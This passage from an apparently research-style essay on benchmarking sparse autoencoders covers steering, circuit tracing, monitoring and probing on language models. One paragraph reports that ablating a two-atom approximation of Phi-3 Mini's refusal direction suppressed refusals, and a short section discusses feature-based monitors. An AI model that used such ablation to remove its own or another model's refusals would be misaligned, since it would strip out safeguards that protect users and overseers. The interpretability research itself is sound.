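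This doesn't show that a typical atom steers well, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches. Their labels may also have been easier to steer toward, since prompting scores improved too. Still, the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original labels, so the choice of features mattered. A benchmark should fix the list of concepts in advance and report steering scores both for the feature that a label suggests and for the best feature found on separate examples. The difference would measure how much poor labels lower the score.

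Some uses of a dictionary don't need its encoder. A steering vector is often the difference between two average activation vectors, so it may not resemble the inputs the encoder was trained on, but a solver can still break it into atoms. In an experiment on the language model Phi-3 Mini, gradient pursuit approximated a refusal direction with two atoms, and removing the approximation from the model's activations suppressed refusals at least as well as removing the original. FISTA yielded the same two atoms, as did comparing the encoder's average codes for harmful and harmless prompts. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, a vector rebuilt from three atoms steered less effectively than the original. Both experiments were small, but they suggest testing how well a few atoms can reproduce a steering vector already known to work.

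### Monitoring and tracing circuits

A monitor needs accurate codes at the speed it has to run, so its developers should look first at the scores with the SAE's own encoder. A high solver score would help them only if they could run the solver fast enough or train a better encoder. Support precision and recall matter most if any nonzero activation sets off the alarm.

Tracing a circuit means working out which features in one layer affect which features in a later one. If the activation vector passes directly from one layer to the next, the contribution of feature j to the value that the later encoder computes for feature i is

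z_j(w_i·a_j)

where z_j and a_j are the earlier feature's coefficient and atom, and w_i is the later encoder's row for feature i. Suppose w_i·a_j is 0.8. In the earlier example with two atoms, feature 2 had a true coefficient of 0.5, so its contribution would be 0.4. The raw inner product gave it a coefficient of 1.1, which would raise the estimated contribution to 0.88 even though the atom is exactly right.

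Circuit analysis requires an accurate atom and an accurate coefficient for the same feature, and separate averages don't show how often a feature has both. If 70% of features have accurate atoms and 70% have accurate coefficients, the share with both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. On synthetic data, the benchmark should report that share.

Replacing the later encoder with a solver makes tracing harder, because a solver has no fixed row w_i to use in the formula. Researchers would have to change the earlier feature, run the solver again and see how the later code changes.

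### Would better codes rescue SAE probes?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help people train classifiers on a language model's activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page, and worked mostly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 features, selected by the same rule as in SAEBench's sparse probing. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

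The researchers picked whichever of several methods did best on validation data, then compared test results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, SAE probes did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also gave no average benefit when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. With mislabelled data, an SAE probe did worse than ordinary logistic regression in a direct comparison.

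Probing uses only the codes, so these results don't test the dictionary directly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that SAEs' failures on unfamiliar data predictably result from using a one-pass encoder. Their synthetic experiments give some reason to think sparse codes could do better. On new combinations of features, a classifier trained on codes from classical dictionary learning was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the activations. However, classical dictionary learning also learned its own dictionary, and it fell behind the linear probe when there were many more features.

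Scoring the dictionary and the encoder separately could help explain one of the failures that Kantamneni and colleagues report. A feature for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as AxBench's detection test. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature was inactive on the French phrase. The encoder may have missed a direction that was present in the French activations, or the atom may represent only the English phrase.

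Running a solver on the French sentences with the same dictionary would help distinguish these explanations. If the solver consistently activated the atom when and only when the phrase was present, the encoder would be the likely cause. If not, researchers could steer the model with the atom while it writes French. An effect on French words for "living room" would suggest that the direction is not specific to English, although the network might not use it to represent the phrase in French.

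A full encoder swap would repeat all 113 tasks with solver codes from the same dictionaries. The solver codes would have to match the encoder's L0, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes. If the solver codes did much better, the original result would be partly due to the encoder. If they did no better, it would be harder to attribute that result to the encoder.

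Neither outcome would change how the SAEs performed with their original encoders. Codes are computed from the activations, so they can't add information. They can only make it easier to learn from a limited number of examples. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage.

Any improvement from a solver would also need a fair comparison with the baselines. When SAE probes could use features from every token instead of only the last one, their win rate against the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the baselines could also use every token, the win rate fell to 8.7%. A solver that uses far more computation on each input should likewise be compared with baselines that get a similar amount.

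### Costs, and the case for keeping an end-to-end score

The extra computation is manageable for reconstruction. At the speed Mendoza-Smith measured for OMP, a million tokens take about 77 seconds. Testing 200 SAEs on a million tokens each, with three solvers of that speed at five values of L0, would take about 64 hours on one graphics processor. Larger dictionaries and FISTA would take longer. Tests that train something new for every set of codes, as RAVEL does with its masks, would add more computation, so a benchmark could run them at a single L0.

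More scores also make it easier to find one that favours a preferred SAE. If two SAEs are equally good and someone makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false difference is about 40%. Existing metrics already disagree enough to allow this. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the average correlation between the rankings from different metrics was 0.44. For four similar SAEs it was 0.08, so the metrics ranked them almost independently. Developers should therefore name the intended use and the main score before they run the tests, and report the other scores as diagnostics.

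Separate scores could also be used to excuse an SAE that doesn't work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an SAE explains 60% of the variance with its own encoder and 61% with the best codes found. Its encoder looks nearly perfect, but only because the dictionary is too poor for better codes to help. Conversely, a dictionary could score 0.90 with a slow solver but 0.60 with the only encoder that is practical to run.

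Chanin's shuffled SAE shows that a dictionary and an encoder can each pass their own tests while the SAE as a whole fails. Dictionary MCC, the score with a common solver, and sparse probing would all miss the damage. Only a test that uses the encoder and dictionary together, such as RAVEL, can detect it.

An end-to-end score is also the only fair way to compare an SAE with methods that have no dictionary, such as prompting or a linear probe. The main result should therefore compare the complete system someone would use, including its method of choosing features, with the best ordinary alternative. If the separate scores suggest that a new encoder would help, the SAE with that encoder should have to pass the same test.
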